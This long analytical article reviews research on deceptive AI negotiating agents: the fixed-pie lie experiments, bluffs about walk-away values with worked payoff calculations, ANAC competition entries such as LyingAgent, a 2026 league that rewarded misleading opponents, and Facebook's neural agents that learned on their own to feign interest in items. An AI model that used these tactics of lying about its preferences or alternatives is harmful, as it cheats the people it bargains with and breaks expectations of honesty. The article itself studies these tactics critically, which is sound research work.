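The agent asked about the person's preferences and stated its own in return. A truthful agent gave its real ranking, while a lying agent claimed to have the same ranking as the person. Nazari, Lucas and Gratch also varied how much the agent demanded. A "fair" agent accepted only deals that gave it at least half of the joint value, and an "exploitative" agent held out for at least 60%. They recruited 223 people through Mechanical Turk and excluded 11 who could not correctly say which goods were worth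 most and least to them, leaving 212 for analysis.

A second experiment used demands of 69% and 76%. For each demand, the next table shows the deal that meets it and gives the person the most points, calculated from the point values above. The last column gives the points each side seems to get if the person believes the lie.

| Agent's demand | True points (agent, person) | Apparent points if the agent lies (agent, person) |
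|---|---|---|
| 50% | 26, 26 | 14, 26 |
| 60% | 32, 20 | 20, 20 |
| 69% | 36, 16 | 24, 16 |
| 76% | 37, 12 | 28, 12 |

At 60%, the lie makes the deal look exactly even. The agent gives up two bars of copper and all the gold, supposedly its favourite, and keeps the rest. Compared with the 26–26 deal, the agent gains 6 points and the person loses 6.

### Did the lie earn the points?

According to the abstract of *Fixed-pie Lie in Action*, the exploitative agent won more points while appearing fair and honest. The chapter doesn't report average scores for the four groups, so readers can't check the size of the gain. The claim is also easy to misunderstand because the truthful exploitative agent held out for 60% too, so it got at least 60% of the joint value whenever it reached a deal.

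Only 6 of the 212 negotiations ended without agreement, so failed deals could have put the truthful agent only slightly behind the lying one. If the four groups were the same size and both exploitative agents always got 32 points from a deal, the truthful agent would average about 29 points even if all six failures were its own, 3 fewer than the lying agent. If the failures were spread more evenly, the difference would be smaller. Most of the exploitative agent's profit therefore came from refusing to settle for less.

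The lie did clearly change how people reacted to this demand. They made more counteroffers to the truthful exploitative agent than to any of the others, and were less satisfied with the result. For satisfaction, the interaction between honesty and the agent's demand was strong (F(1,208) = 14.88, p < .001, d = 0.55). Lying brought no such benefit when the agent was fair.

This experiment also includes the condition missing in 2016, an honest agent that asks for a fair deal. On this task, such an agent would get 26 points and a lying exploitative agent would get 32. People did not show the same dissatisfaction with the liar as with the truthful exploitative agent. The 6-point difference is probably the best way to understand the abstract's claim. It combines the effects of a bigger demand and a lie that makes the demand easier to accept.

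Participants' ratings of the agent's honesty after the negotiation did not depend significantly on whether it had told the truth (p = .22 for the overall effect). They rated the truthful exploitative agent and the lying fair agent as less honest than the other two. Nazari, Lucas and Gratch suggest that people distrust an agent that gives up too much or too little. The calculated deals fit this explanation well. By the values each agent claimed, the truthful exploitative agent got 32 points and the person got 20, while the lying fair agent got 14 and the person got 26. The two agents that people trusted more offered deals that looked even.

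The evidence that the lying agent also seemed fair is weaker. According to the chapter's discussion, participants rated the lying exploitative agent as fairer than the truthful one, but the chapter's results include no statistical test of those ratings.

People didn't see through the lie, even though an agent that claims to prefer gold but keeps asking for iron reveals its real preference. A likely reason, according to Johnson and Gratch in *The Impact of Implicit Information Exchange in Human-agent Negotiations*, is that novice negotiators pay attention to explicit statements about what the other side wants but discount the information in its offers.

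### Asking for more than the lie could hide

In the second experiment, the agent demanded 69% or 76% of the joint value, again either lying or telling the truth. Nazari, Lucas and Gratch recruited 114 people and excluded one. They report that 18 of 109 negotiations failed, though the degrees of freedom in their tests fit all 113 remaining participants.

People still made fewer offers to the lying agents, an average of 1.90 against 3.22 for the truthful ones (p = .006). But lying no longer had a significant effect on satisfaction (p = .46) or on how honest the agent seemed (p = .31). This may be because the agent now asked for so much that no claim about its ranking could make the deal look even. To a person who believed the lie, the 69% deal would still appear to give the agent 24 points to their 16, and the 76% deal 28 to their 12.

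This also makes the number of offers harder to interpret. Nazari, Lucas and Gratch treat each counteroffer as a sign that the person is dissatisfied with the agent's proposals. The satisfaction ratings support this in the first experiment, but not in the second. Perhaps people made more offers to the truthful agents because they knew what those agents wanted, and so could think of more trades to suggest than people who believed that both sides wanted the same things.

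The abstract describes people in this experiment as unhappy and unsatisfied, which is a little strong for their ratings. On a 7-point scale with a midpoint of 4, ratings averaged 4.41 when the agent demanded 69% and 3.77 when it demanded 76%, and the difference was not significant (p = .10).

Nazari, Lucas and Gratch say that these greedier agents gained more, but expect the gain to be short-lived because people might refuse to deal with them again. Even the immediate gain may have been negligible. If every successful deal had been the 36–16 one, and 18 of 113 negotiations had failed, the agent would have averaged about 31 points. An agent that got 32 points from each deal and failed at the first experiment's overall rate would also average about 31. The person would average about 14 points with the greedier agent, down from nearly 20. These estimates are rough because they compare separate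 groups of participants and assume the same failure rate whether or not the agent lied.

### Why the two results can't be subtracted

Withholding lowered both sides' scores and caused more failures, while lying made people readier to accept a greedy deal. These results don't show that lying works better than withholding, because the agents used the two tactics in different negotiations. The strategic agents in *Grumpy & Pinocchio* aimed for a roughly even split, and none of them asked for 60%. Neither experiment tested an agent that demanded 60% and refused to discuss its preferences. Such an agent might have done as well as the liar, or it might have failed far more often.

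The goods differed too. In Mell and Gratch's study, the person and the agent ranked the goods in exactly opposite orders, but in the other study, two of the four goods were equally valuable to both sides. A person who never learned the agent's preferences therefore had more trades to miss in Mell and Gratch's study. Effect sizes don't solve this problem, because d depends on how much scores vary within a group, and a few failed negotiations can change that variation a great deal.

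The 2016 experiment paired the same offer with a lie, the truth or silence, and people accepted the offer far less often after silence than after the lie. That agrees with the failures Mell and Gratch found, but the 2016 participants could not get an answer by disclosing something first. A live version would need three agents that negotiate over the same goods and make the same demand, one that answers truthfully, one that declines to answer and one that lies.

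Joint value would be a poor way to compare those agents. Mell and Gratch used it as their main measure of the damage from withholding, which works because both sides lost. It would not show the damage from a successful lie with the payoff table Nazari, Lucas and Gratch used. There, the honest 26–26 deal and the dishonest 32–20 deal both total 52, although the person gets 6 points less in the dishonest one.

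## Bluffing about the walk-away value

The fixed-pie lie makes an uneven deal look even. An agent can also get an uneven deal by persuading the person that it would otherwise leave. Suppose that on the four-good table, where the agent gets 4 points without a deal, it is honest about preferring iron and gold but falsely claims to have another offer worth 40 points. The best deal for the person that beats this offer gives the agent 41 points and the person 26. The fixed-pie lie leads to the same division, but the person thinks the agent got 24. With the bluff, they can see that the agent gets more, but they may accept because 26 points is better than the 4 they would get without a deal and the agent seems to gain only 1 point over its other offer.

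Unlike the fixed-pie lie, a bluff about the walk-away value can fail even when the person believes it, because the claimed value may be too low or too high. Claiming another offer worth 30 points would gain the agent nothing against a person who was already going to propose a deal worth 35 to each of them. Claiming one worth 50, the most the goods could be worth to the agent, would end the negotiation, since no deal could improve on it.

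### The best bluff in a sale

The bluff works even when the two sides are negotiating only over price. The following example is invented, and its figures are calculated. A seller would accept any price of 60 or more. The most the buyer would pay is equally likely to be anywhere from 60 to 100, and the seller doesn't know the exact figure. Each side states a limit. If the buyer's stated limit is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the price halfway between the two. Otherwise, there is no deal. For now, the buyer always states their true limit.

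A truthful seller always reaches a deal. The buyer's limit averages 80, so the price averages 70 and each side gains 10 on average. If the seller instead claims a limit of $s$, its average gain is

$$\frac{100-s}{40}\times\left(\frac{3s+100}{4}-60\right)$$

The first part is the chance that the buyer can pay $s$. The second is the average price when they can, minus the 60 that the seller would have accepted. A higher claim raises the price but makes a deal less likely. The seller does best by claiming about 73.3, which earns them 13.3 on average.

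This bluff prevents a third of the deals. It cuts the buyer's average gain from 10 to 4.4 and the joint value from 20 to 17.8. Four-fifths of the buyer's loss goes to the seller through higher prices, and the rest comes from the failed deals. A buyer who still makes a deal may not notice any loss. If their limit is 100, they pay 86.7 and think each side has gained 13.3, when the seller has gained 26.7.

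If the seller claims a walk-away value above about 86.7, it earns less than it would by telling the truth, because over two-thirds of buyers can't pay that much.

The example also assumes that the seller sticks to its claim. In ordinary haggling, a seller who hears that the buyer can't pay 73.3 can find some reason to accept 65. This saves the deal but suggests that the first claim was false.

### When the buyer shades the truth too

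Buyers have the same reason to understate their limits. *Bargaining under Incomplete Information* (Chatterjee and Samuelson, 1983) analysed the split-the-difference rule when each side knows only its own limit. Suppose each limit is equally likely to be anywhere from 60 to 100. In one equilibrium, where neither side could do better by changing only its own strategy, a seller with a true limit of $c$ claims $\frac{2}{3}c + 30$ and a buyer with a true limit of $v$ claims $\frac{2}{3}v + 23.3$. They reach a deal only if the buyer's true limit is at least 10 above the seller's.

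A seller who would accept as little as 60 therefore claims a minimum of 70, and a buyer who would pay up to 100 claims a maximum of 90. The average results for that seller are as follows:

| | Deals reached | Seller's gain | Buyer's gain | Joint value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both tell the truth | 100% | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Only the seller bluffs | 67% | 13.3 | 4.4 | 17.8 |
| Both shade the truth | 75% | 11.3 | 7.5 | 18.8 |

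By shading, the buyer recovers more than half of what they lost to the bluff. More deals also go through than when the seller bluffs against an honest buyer, because a seller who expects low offers claims less. A seller with a limit of 60 can exaggerate a lot and still find a buyer, but averaged over all possible sellers, mutual shading cuts the share of negotiations that end in a deal from 50% to 28%, and the joint value from 6.7 to 5.6. The deals lost are those worth less than 10 to the two sides combined.

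Better rules can't remove this loss. *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (Myerson and Satterthwaite, 1983) proved that when each side's limit is private and it is uncertain whether any price would suit both, no voluntary procedure can secure every worthwhile deal between self-interested parties without an outside subsidy. The paper also showed that for evenly spread limits like these, the equilibrium above gives the highest average joint value possible. Against such a buyer, it is unrealistic to expect complete honesty from both sides. An agent that bargains with people may have an easier time if people are more honest than the theory assumes.

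### Agents that concealed or held out

To test this lie on people, researchers need an agent that can make a claim about its limit, which many early agents couldn't do. *Automated Negotiations* (Lin and Kraus) reviews seven agents tested with people and notes that much work in the field restricted the parties to offers and counteroffers. An agent limited to these moves can refuse to go below a price, but it can't lie about the lowest price it would take.

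Lin and Kraus do not describe any of the seven agents as stating a false walk-away value. The closest is Diplomat, which decided partly at random whether to keep its agreements in the board game Diplomacy, where players negotiate alliances and can mislead one another. Breaking an agreement is a different deception from overstating an alternative, and Diplomat played too few games with people to give statistically reliable results.

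The Cliff-Edge agent, by Katz and Kraus, looked for people's limits without claiming anything about its own. It played the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a division of some money and the other either accepts it or rejects it, leaving both with nothing. The agent met a different person each time, offering more after a rejection and less after an acceptance, and it earned more on average than people did. By contrast, Lin and Kraus report that when an agent kept repeating the offer that game theory recommended, people became frustrated and the negotiation often ended without a deal.

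*A study of computational and human strategies in revelation games* (Peled, Gal and Kraus, 2014) used a game in which two players traded coloured chips to cross a board to a goal square. Each player's goal was private. On one of the two boards, the goal determined the player's walk-away value, which was the score it would get without a trade. A "weak" player lacked two of the chips it needed and would score 70, while a "strong" player lacked one and would score 90. Before bargaining, each player could reveal its goal or hide it, but could not lie about it. One player then made an offer, and the other could accept it or make a final counteroffer.

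Their agent, SIGAL, used records of earlier games to predict which offers people would accept. It played 238 games with people, and the researchers compared them with games between people. People accepted 83% of SIGAL's final offers and 63% of those from other people. Its final offers gave the person an average of 110 points above their walk-away value, compared with 81 for people's offers. Overall, people gained 112 points when they played SIGAL and 91 when they played each other.

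One version of SIGAL always revealed its goal and another never did, and their scores did not differ significantly. On IAGO, though, the agents that withheld their preferences did worse. Withholding may have done less harm in the chip game because each player had only two possible goals, and because nobody could spend the bargaining time asking questions. People who revealed their own goal got worse opening offers from SIGAL. Those offers favoured SIGAL by 14 points, while the offers to people who hadn't revealed their goal favoured the person by 3.

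Peled and colleagues use "bluffing" for players who hid their goal and asked for more chips than they needed. Strong players did this in 65% of games on that board. They acted as if their alternative was worse than it was, because a player who seemed to need two chips in this game could expect to be offered two. This is the reverse of the seller's bluff. The players also didn't state anything false.

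The researchers also tested an agent that assumed people would accept anything better than their walk-away value. On average, its final offers would have gained the agent 215 points and the person 25, and people rejected 54% of them. A bluff might make such offers easier to accept by hiding how much the agent gains, but this agent made no claims that could have hidden its gain. Participants also lost no money by refusing, since they received the same compensation whatever they scored.

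In the follow-up, *An Agent Design for Repeated Negotiation and Information Revelation with People* (2013), Peled, Gal and Kraus had players hide their chips instead of their goals, and paid participants according to their scores. Over up to five rounds, each player could reveal chips a few at a time, but again could not lie about them. The agent, MERN, made tough offers until the last round. In rounds 1 to 4, its proposals would have left it 32.7 points ahead of the person on average, but in the last round they would have left it 42.5 points behind.

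| | Average score | Reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
| MERN, playing people (24 games) | 101.9 | 96% |
| People playing MERN | 85.8 | not reported |
| People playing each other (15 games) | 64.0 | 60% |

MERN's behaviour might have led a person to think it would never settle for less, but it made no such claim. If it had called its second-round offer final, that would have been a false statement of intention. It is unclear how much MERN gained by holding out, because it was also much better than people at finding efficient trades (78% of its proposals were efficient, against 17% of theirs), and no version of it did the same calculations but made softer offers.

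Neither SIGAL nor MERN can show what a person loses to an agent that lies about its limit, and there is little direct evidence on this. Some entrants in the Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC), which added a league against human opponents in 2017, made claims about their BATNA, and researchers have since given language models secret reservation prices. The effects of discovering such a lie are easier to see in bargaining between people.

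### When the other side finds out

In *Deception and Retribution in Repeated Ultimatum Bargaining*, Boles, Croson and Murnighan had 110 pairs of students play four ultimatum games by computer, with the same partner and in the same roles. The proposer divided $27 in the first game, then $47, $25 and $13. If the responder refused an offer, the proposer got nothing and the responder got an outside option of between $1 and $5. The responder sent a message before each offer, and the proposer sent one with it. The students were paid their earnings from two games, one chosen at random from each half of the experiment.

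In some pairs, the responder knew only that the sum was between $10 and $50, so the proposer could understate it. In some, the proposer knew only that the responder's outside option was between $1 and $8, so the responder could exaggerate it. The sum was the most the proposer could give away, so understating it was like a buyer understating what they can pay.

Responders were deceptive in 61 of 440 games, but this probably did not earn them more. Responders who lied more tended to receive smaller shares (a correlation of −0.22), although low offers may have prompted some of the lies. In *Cheap talk in bargaining experiments*, Croson, Boles and Murnighan report that lies about private information, and threats that nobody should believe, influence offers and responses.

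Hiding the outside option seems to have helped responders more clearly. Proposers who knew its value offered 41.2% of the money on average, while those who never learned it offered 46.6%. Boles and colleagues suggest that the uncertainty was enough to make proposers offer more. They calculate that a proposer who knows the outside option is $2 needs to offer only slightly more than that. If it could be anything up to $8, and the proposer has $27 to divide, the most profitable offer is $8, because the extra chance of agreement is worth more than the money given away. The responder can therefore benefit without saying anything, but some responders with hidden options did lie, so the difference in offers may not be due to silence alone.

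After two games, some pairs learned the true amounts. In the third game, responders who had just discovered that the proposer had lied about the sum accepted only 36% of offers, compared with 79% among responders whose proposers had lied without being exposed. The exposed liars offered more of the money on average (50%, compared with 45% for the unexposed liars), so smaller offers don't explain the difference. But these figures come from only 11 and 14 pairs, and the test of whether exposure mattered more for liars than for honest proposers fell just short of significance (p = .07).

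Punishing the liars cost responders money. Those who had discovered a lie earned an average of $6.45 in the third game, compared with $11.05 for those who had been deceived but didn't know it.

The experiment gives no matching acceptance rates for exposed lies about the outside option, which are closer to the seller's bluff. Proposers rated deceptive responders as less trustworthy than honest ones (5.7 against 6.6 on a nine-point scale) and were less keen to deal with them again (5.4 against 6.8), but these averages include both exposed and unexposed lies.

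If buyers punished an exposed bluff as severely as these responders punished proposers, the seller in the worked example could lose more from being found out than the 3.3 it gains by bluffing instead of telling the truth. Suppose the seller meets the same buyer for a second sale, is honest this time, and would normally expect to gain 10. A fall of 43 percentage points in the chance of agreement would cost it 4.3. With one repeat sale, the bluff would still pay unless the buyer found out more than about three-quarters of the time. With a second repeat sale and the same loss, that threshold would fall to about 39%.

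## Agents entered in the ANAC competitions against people

A controlled experiment can compare a lying agent with an honest version of itself, while a competition tests whether it also beats agents that other people have designed to win by different means. The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC) has run every year since 2010, mostly with programs bargaining against each other. In 2017, it added the Human-Agent League, in which agents from several universities bargained with people on the IAGO platform.

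### The 2017 league

*Results of the First Annual Human-Agent League of the Automated Negotiating Agents* (Mell, Gratch and colleagues, 2018) describes a single ten-minute negotiation over four goods, with 3, 2, 6 and 3 items. The six-item good was worth the most to both sides, but they valued the two three-item goods differently. All the items together were worth the same to each side, and each side had a BATNA. The agents' designers knew that the totals would be equal but not what each good would be worth.

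The organisers recruited adults living in the United States through Mechanical Turk and tested each agent against 25 of them. Each person negotiated with only one agent. Participants received a payment whatever the result, plus tickets for a lottery of $10 prizes if they did well. The organisers excluded ten people whose agents had crashed.

Agents competed for separate prizes for points and likeability. The points prize depended only on the points the agent earned. For likeability, participants used seven-point scales to say how satisfied they were with the agreement, how much they liked the agent, and whether they would negotiate with it again.

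People chose their messages from a menu, but agents could send any message. The rules therefore allowed an agent to lie about its preferences or its BATNA, and Mell and colleagues mention lying as one of the possibly unethical strategies that a designer has to consider.

The organisers gave every team the code for Pinocchio, the friendly and truthful agent from Mell and Gratch's experiment, and used it as the baseline. The table gives each agent's average relative to Pinocchio's, where the results paper includes this comparison.

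| Agent | Strategy | Kind of tactic | Points | Likeability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LyingAgent | Claimed to want the same goods as the person; friendly | Lying | +9.64 | Below −1.47 |
| Cena | Opened by asking for 90% of the value; tough talk and anger; conceded slowly | Hard bargaining | +6.86 | Below −1.47 |
| Wotan | Opened high but conceded further and faster than Cena; neutral tone | Milder hard bargaining | Not stated | −1.18 |
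| Elphaba | Showed anger, happiness or sadness depending on how consistent the person's statements were | Neither | Not stated | −1.47 |
| Murphy | Assumed the worst about the person's preferences; told jokes | Neither | Not stated | Below −1.47 |

The labels are based on the paper's descriptions of the agents, not on the agents' names. Only LyingAgent's description includes a false preference statement. None of the descriptions mentions withholding preferences or making a false claim about a BATNA. The paper does not report how many points people earned, so how much they lost is unknown.

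### Lying against hard bargaining

LyingAgent came from Zahra Nazari, who had also led the live experiments on the fixed-pie lie. It scored highest, with a large lead over Pinocchio. For scale, Pinocchio averaged about 24 points per negotiation the following year on tasks with the same structure.

Pinocchio is a poor honest control for LyingAgent, though, because an agent could outscore it just by asking for more. Pinocchio made offers only in reply to the person's, and it gave items away one at a time in a deliberately fair way. In Mell and Gratch's experiment, it had been the only agent that scored lower than people on average.

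Cena is a more useful comparison because it did ask for more, and its description mentions no false preferences. It finished 2.78 points behind LyingAgent, but the difference was not statistically significant. With at most 25 negotiations per agent, a real advantage for lying could easily have gone undetected, but the results give no good evidence of one. Cena also used anger, so its score doesn't show what a high demand would have earned by itself.

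The agent seems to have had less to hide in this task than in the four-good table, since both sides really did want the six-item good most. Suppose the items were worth 3, 2, 4 and 1 points each to the person and 1, 2, 4 and 3 to the agent, in the order given above. An honest deal could give each side 23 points. If the agent claimed to share the person's values, its best deal that still appeared to give the person at least half would be worth 21 points to the person and 25 to the agent, a gain of 2 for the agent. The real values may have allowed a larger gain, but a lead of nearly 10 points over Pinocchio probably had other causes too.

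Mell and colleagues say that LyingAgent convinced people they were getting a fair deal when the true split was much closer to 70/30. Misleading people about the agent's preferences can't by itself make a 70/30 split look even. Suppose all the goods together are worth 100 points to each side. A person who thinks the agent shares their values will see a deal as even when their own share is worth 50 points. For those 50 points to be 30% of the joint value, the agent would need about 117 points, which is more than all the goods are worth to it. The agent can get at most 100 points, or two-thirds of the joint value, from a deal that looks even. Either the usual split was less lopsided than 70/30, or LyingAgent also got people to accept deals that looked uneven.

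LyingAgent did better when people told it more about their preferences (p = .027) and worse when it made more offers (p = .001). Making more offers hurt its results less when people had told it more about their preferences (p = .044). This fits the simulations by Gratch and colleagues, where the fixed-pie lie worked best once the agent knew the person's whole ranking. But the analysis covers only 21 negotiations, and the agent may have made more offers to people who were harder to please.

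The likeability ratings are the best evidence that the lie hid an uneven deal. People liked Cena and Wotan significantly less when those agents took a larger share of the points. The trend was negative for every agent except LyingAgent, whose trend was slightly positive but not significant. The lie may have weakened the link between taking more points and being disliked. However, people's opinions of LyingAgent varied a great deal, and Mell and colleagues don't report a test of whether its trend differed from the others'. On average, people still liked LyingAgent less than Pinocchio, Wotan or Elphaba.

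### The 2018 trade-off between success and likeability

In 2018, each agent faced about 25 people, and each person negotiated with the same agent three times, for seven minutes each time. Agents could again send any message. The organisers ranked agents by total points. Mell, Gratch and colleagues (2019) explain in *The Likeability-Success Tradeoff* that the organisers dropped the likeability prize because they expected unpopular agents to lose points in later rounds.

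There were ten entries. The results paper states the averages below and shows the rest only in charts. It again gives no numbers for people's points.

| Agent | Strategy | Points over three negotiations | Likeability (out of 21) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equalist | Offered a favour in the first negotiation, collected one in the second, bargained hard in the third | 89.72 | Not stated |
| XDS | Looked for deals that helped both sides; tried to allow for lies by the person | Second place | Not stated |
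| Pinocchio (baseline) | Conceded readily; behaved the same way each time | 72.82 | 15.8 |
| Emma | Counted items early in each negotiation and considered their value later | 68.35 | Not stated |
| Glinda | A friendlier version of Elphaba | Not stated | 17.7 |
| Quirinal | Inferred preferences from offers and statements; accepted worse deals as time passed | Not stated | 12.2 |
| Athena | Refused to concede to aggressive people; cooperated with passive ones | Not stated | Not stated |
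| Keni | Took goods that seemed unimportant to the person; conciliatory | Not stated | Not stated |
| Morty | Stalled in the first negotiation to gather information | Not stated | Not stated |

The paper doesn't describe the other two entries, Cyh and Smoc. None of the nine descriptions includes lying about preferences or a BATNA, or refusing to reveal preferences. Equalist and Athena bargained hard in some situations, and Morty gained information by stalling, which didn't require it to say anything false.

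Equalist's success came mainly from the second negotiation. It averaged 24.5 points in the first and 36.1 in the second, which leaves about 29 for the third. Mell and colleagues suggest that people understood they owed the agent a favour but had trouble judging its size.

Equalist also gave up little by doing the first favour. It scored only 0.3 points below the all-agent average of 24.8 in the first negotiation, and 9.4 points above average in the second. If it described an ordinary deal as a generous one, that would be misleading, much like pretending to sacrifice a good it didn't want. The paper doesn't report Equalist's wording, so we don't know whether it did this.

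Across the whole competition, people liked an agent less when it finished further ahead of them (p < .01), and more when the two sides reached a higher joint value (p < .001). Mell and colleagues call this a trade-off between likeability and success, but acknowledge that the direction of cause is uncertain. People may like an agent less because it beat them, or they may bargain differently with an agent they dislike.

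Both results could also have a simpler explanation. If $A$ is the agent's score and $P$ is the person's, the agent's lead is $A-P$ and the joint value is $A+P$. The person's own score is then

$$P = \frac{(A+P)-(A-P)}{2}$$

A person's score therefore rises with joint value and falls with the agent's lead. People may simply like an agent more when they do well, which would explain both correlations. This is especially plausible because one of the three likeability questions was about their satisfaction with the agreement.

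It wouldn't explain the interaction that Mell and colleagues also found (p = .018). When joint value was high, agents with bigger leads were liked less. This pattern disappeared when joint value was low, but the paper's results section reports that winning then went with higher likeability, while its discussion reports no correlation.

Mell and colleagues offer two explanations. People who miss the good trades may not realise that they are losing, or they may object less to an uneven split when there is no extra value to share. The first explanation resembles how the fixed-pie lie works, but the pattern appeared in a competition where none of the described agents lied.

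The trade-off is therefore little evidence about deception in particular. The 2018 agents differed in tone, concessions, use of offers and how they changed from round to round, but the descriptions don't show that they differed in whether they lied. The different pattern for LyingAgent in 2017 is more relevant, although that comparison doesn't separate the effect of lying from the effects of friendliness and a high demand.

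### Meeting the same person again

After the 2017 league, the organisers predicted that short-sighted strategies like LyingAgent's and Cena's might backfire in repeated negotiations, where their scores could fall sharply in later rounds. The prediction was sensible, because Boles and colleagues had found that people rejected many more offers from partners whose lies they had discovered. But no agent in the 2018 competition was described as lying, so its results couldn't test the prediction for lying agents.

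If LyingAgent had kept its 2017 lead of 9.64 points over Pinocchio in the first of three negotiations, it would have fallen behind Pinocchio overall only by averaging more than roughly 4.8 points below it in the other two. An average lead of about 3.6 points in those two negotiations would have matched Equalist's total lead over Pinocchio of 16.9 points, so LyingAgent could still have challenged for first place if its advantage had shrunk by more than half after the first negotiation.

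Whether a lying agent would lose that much depends on whether people noticed the lie. The organisers describe no step in the 2018 or 2019 format that revealed the agent's true preferences between rounds, so a person would have had to work out the lie from the agent's behaviour. In the repeated negotiations that 吉岡 and 藤田 later ran outside the league, the fixed-pie lie brought no significant gain.

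The 2019 league also used three seven-minute negotiations with the same person. *Challenges and Main Results of the Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC) 2019* (Aydoğan, Baarslag and colleagues, 2020) reports that the organisers added a larger opportunity for trade between the first negotiation and the third. An agent could do well by conceding something early and gaining more at the end, if the person was still willing to cooperate.

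The two best agents, Dona and Draft, succeeded instead by changing the negotiation procedure. Dona changed the interface to tell people to answer its questions with the emoji buttons. Draft made people describe their preferences in a fixed order. Aydoğan and colleagues conclude that people tend to follow an automated opponent's changes to the procedure.

Neither agent is described as stating a false preference. Both seem to have benefited from controlling how the person communicated, which may be an easier way to gain an informational advantage than lying. This control could still mislead people who thought the platform had imposed the agent's rules, but Aydoğan and colleagues don't report whether anyone thought so.

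For the next competition, the organisers decided to fix the interface in advance and let people set their own preferences. This should make the fixed-pie lie harder to plan, because a designer could no longer count on the two sides wanting different things. An agent called Pilot won in 2020, but this doesn't show whether lying would have helped against the same person. The agents differed in many ways, so their ranking can't isolate the effect of one tactic.

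### The 2025 pilot and the return of messages

The league used IAGO until 2022, according to ANAC's *Call for Submissions* for 2026. In August 2025, the organisers tested a replacement platform at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI) in Montreal. ANAC's *HAN 2025 Pilot* (2025) lists 27 people and 1,452 negotiations. The pilot ranked the people, not the agents, and offered up to $1,000 in prizes to those who scored best.

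The person and the agent could only accept an offer, replace it with another or end the negotiation. They had five minutes and up to 100 offers. An agent couldn't state a false preference under these rules, but it could make offers that misled the person about what it wanted.

Only 40% to 49% of negotiations ended in agreement, depending on the scenario, compared with 97% in Nazari, Lucas and Gratch's first experiment. The scoring probably explains much of this difference. For anyone who played a scenario more than four times, only their three best results counted, so they could reject a mediocre offer and try again with little risk to their score. The two winners played 177 and 203 negotiations. People who could try again so easily would also have had little reason to fear a bluff about walking away.

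The 2026 Human-Agent League brought back messages with far fewer restrictions, letting both sides write whatever they liked alongside their offers. ANAC also allowed designers to build agents by writing prompts for a large language model. Entries first faced language models that simulated human negotiators, and the selected agents then bargained with people recruited online. The organisers planned to judge these agents by the value they obtained and by people's answers to questionnaires. The call invites agents to use text to "influence or inform" people and does not mention false statements.

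ANAC's *Human-Agent Negotiation* (2026) says the organisers announced winners for both measures on 20 August 2026. Even a full ranking would not show how much the agents gained by lying unless someone also compared their messages with their true preferences.

### A league that rewarded misleading other agents

A separate 2026 contest, the Automated Negotiation League, made deception part of the score, but its opponents were all programs. Baarslag (2026) says in *The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition at IJCAI 2026* that each entry would face other submitted agents.

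ANAC's *Automated Negotiation League (ANL) 2026* (2026) introduces the challenge with a version of the fixed-pie lie, in which Anna, who likes bananas least, pretends to share Bart's love of them. Agents in the league, however, could only make offers, accept them or walk away, so they had to mislead through their offers rather than in words.

Each agent also had to estimate its opponent's preferences. For agents A and B, A's score was

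$$\frac{u_A(o)-r_A}{\max(u_A)-r_A}+\frac{\tau_A}{\tau_A+\tau_B}$$

Here $u_A(o)$ is the value of the outcome to A, $r_A$ is A's walk-away value and $\max(u_A)$ is the value of A's best possible outcome. The first part of the score therefore runs from 0, for an outcome no better than walking away, to 1, for A's best possible outcome.

The second part divides one extra point between the agents. $\tau_A$ measures how accurately A estimated B's preferences, and $\tau_B$ how accurately B estimated A's. Each comes from Kendall's rank correlation, $d$, which compares the estimated order of preference with the true one. The correlation is 1 if the orders match, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The league rescaled it to between 0 and 1 using $\tau = \frac{1}{2}(1+d)$.

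Suppose that A estimates B's preferences fairly well, with $d = 0.6$ and so $\tau_A = 0.8$. A's part of the extra point then depends on B's estimate:

| B's estimate of A's preferences | $d$ | $\tau_B$ | A's part of the extra point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairly accurate | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.50 |
| Unrelated to the truth | 0 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| Partly reversed | −0.5 | 0.25 | 0.76 |

If A's offers only hide its preferences, B might end up with an estimate unrelated to the truth. The formula gives A a higher score if its offers make B believe something close to the opposite. But the score doesn't show which of these A was trying to do, or whether B's software was just bad at estimating preferences.

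A could also increase its share by learning more about B, without misleading B. If both agents' estimates were unrelated to the truth, each agent would get 0.50. If A then learned B's ranking perfectly while B still knew nothing useful, A's share would rise to 0.67.

Misleading offers are risky because the opponent can accept them. If Anna asks for the bananas to make Bart think she loves them, she may end up with bananas. In the table's example, moving B from a fairly accurate estimate to a useless one adds about 0.12 points to A's score, which would offset losing 12% of the possible gain over its walk-away value. An agent could therefore rank well by misleading its opponents even if it got worse deals as a result. One would have to look at the first part of the score separately to learn whether deception improved the deals.

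The rules also prevented agents from carrying information from one negotiation to the next, so an agent couldn't learn to distrust an opponent that had misled it before.

ANAC's *Automated Negotiation League* (2026) reports that the organisers announced the winners in Bremen on 20 August 2026 and archived the final standings separately. ChangAgent is first with 5,154 points and AgentNexus_2.0 second with 5,092 on a frozen leaderboard from a tournament of 25,600 negotiations. This leaderboard is not the final ranking and includes some agents that did not qualify for the official competition, in which 32 entries were due to run.

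Success in this league might not carry over to bargaining with people. People can have a fixed-pie bias, which a program lacks unless its designer adds it. They can also resent a deal they think is unfair, and the league's scoring had no equivalent of that resentment.

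## A neural negotiator that feigned interest without being told to: Facebook's 2017 experiment

Researchers wrote the fixed-pie lie into their agents as a rule. Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017), in *Deal or No Deal?*, reported a similar tactic in agents that had no such rule. The team, mostly from Facebook AI Research, trained neural networks to bargain in English by imitating people, then trained them further to win more points. Some of the agents asked for items worth nothing to them and later gave those items up as if compromising. Lewis and colleagues concluded that the agents had learned to deceive without anyone designing them to.

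### Books, hats and balls

Two parties divide a set of five to seven books, hats and balls. Each has its own private values for the three types, and the full set is worth 10 points to each side. If they don't agree, both get nothing, so neither has a better alternative to bluff about.

The parties write whatever they like to each other until one declares a deal. Each then separately enters the division it thinks they agreed on. If the entries differ, both score zero.

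Every item is worth something to at least one party, so an item that is worthless to the agent is worth something to the person. The agent can therefore safely pretend that giving it up is a sacrifice.

For training data, the researchers collected 5,808 dialogues between pairs of people on Mechanical Turk. They paid 15 cents per dialogue, plus 5 cents for a maximum score. About 80% of the pairs agreed on a deal, and people averaged 6.0 points, which appears to include failed negotiations as zeros.

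### From imitating people to planning for points

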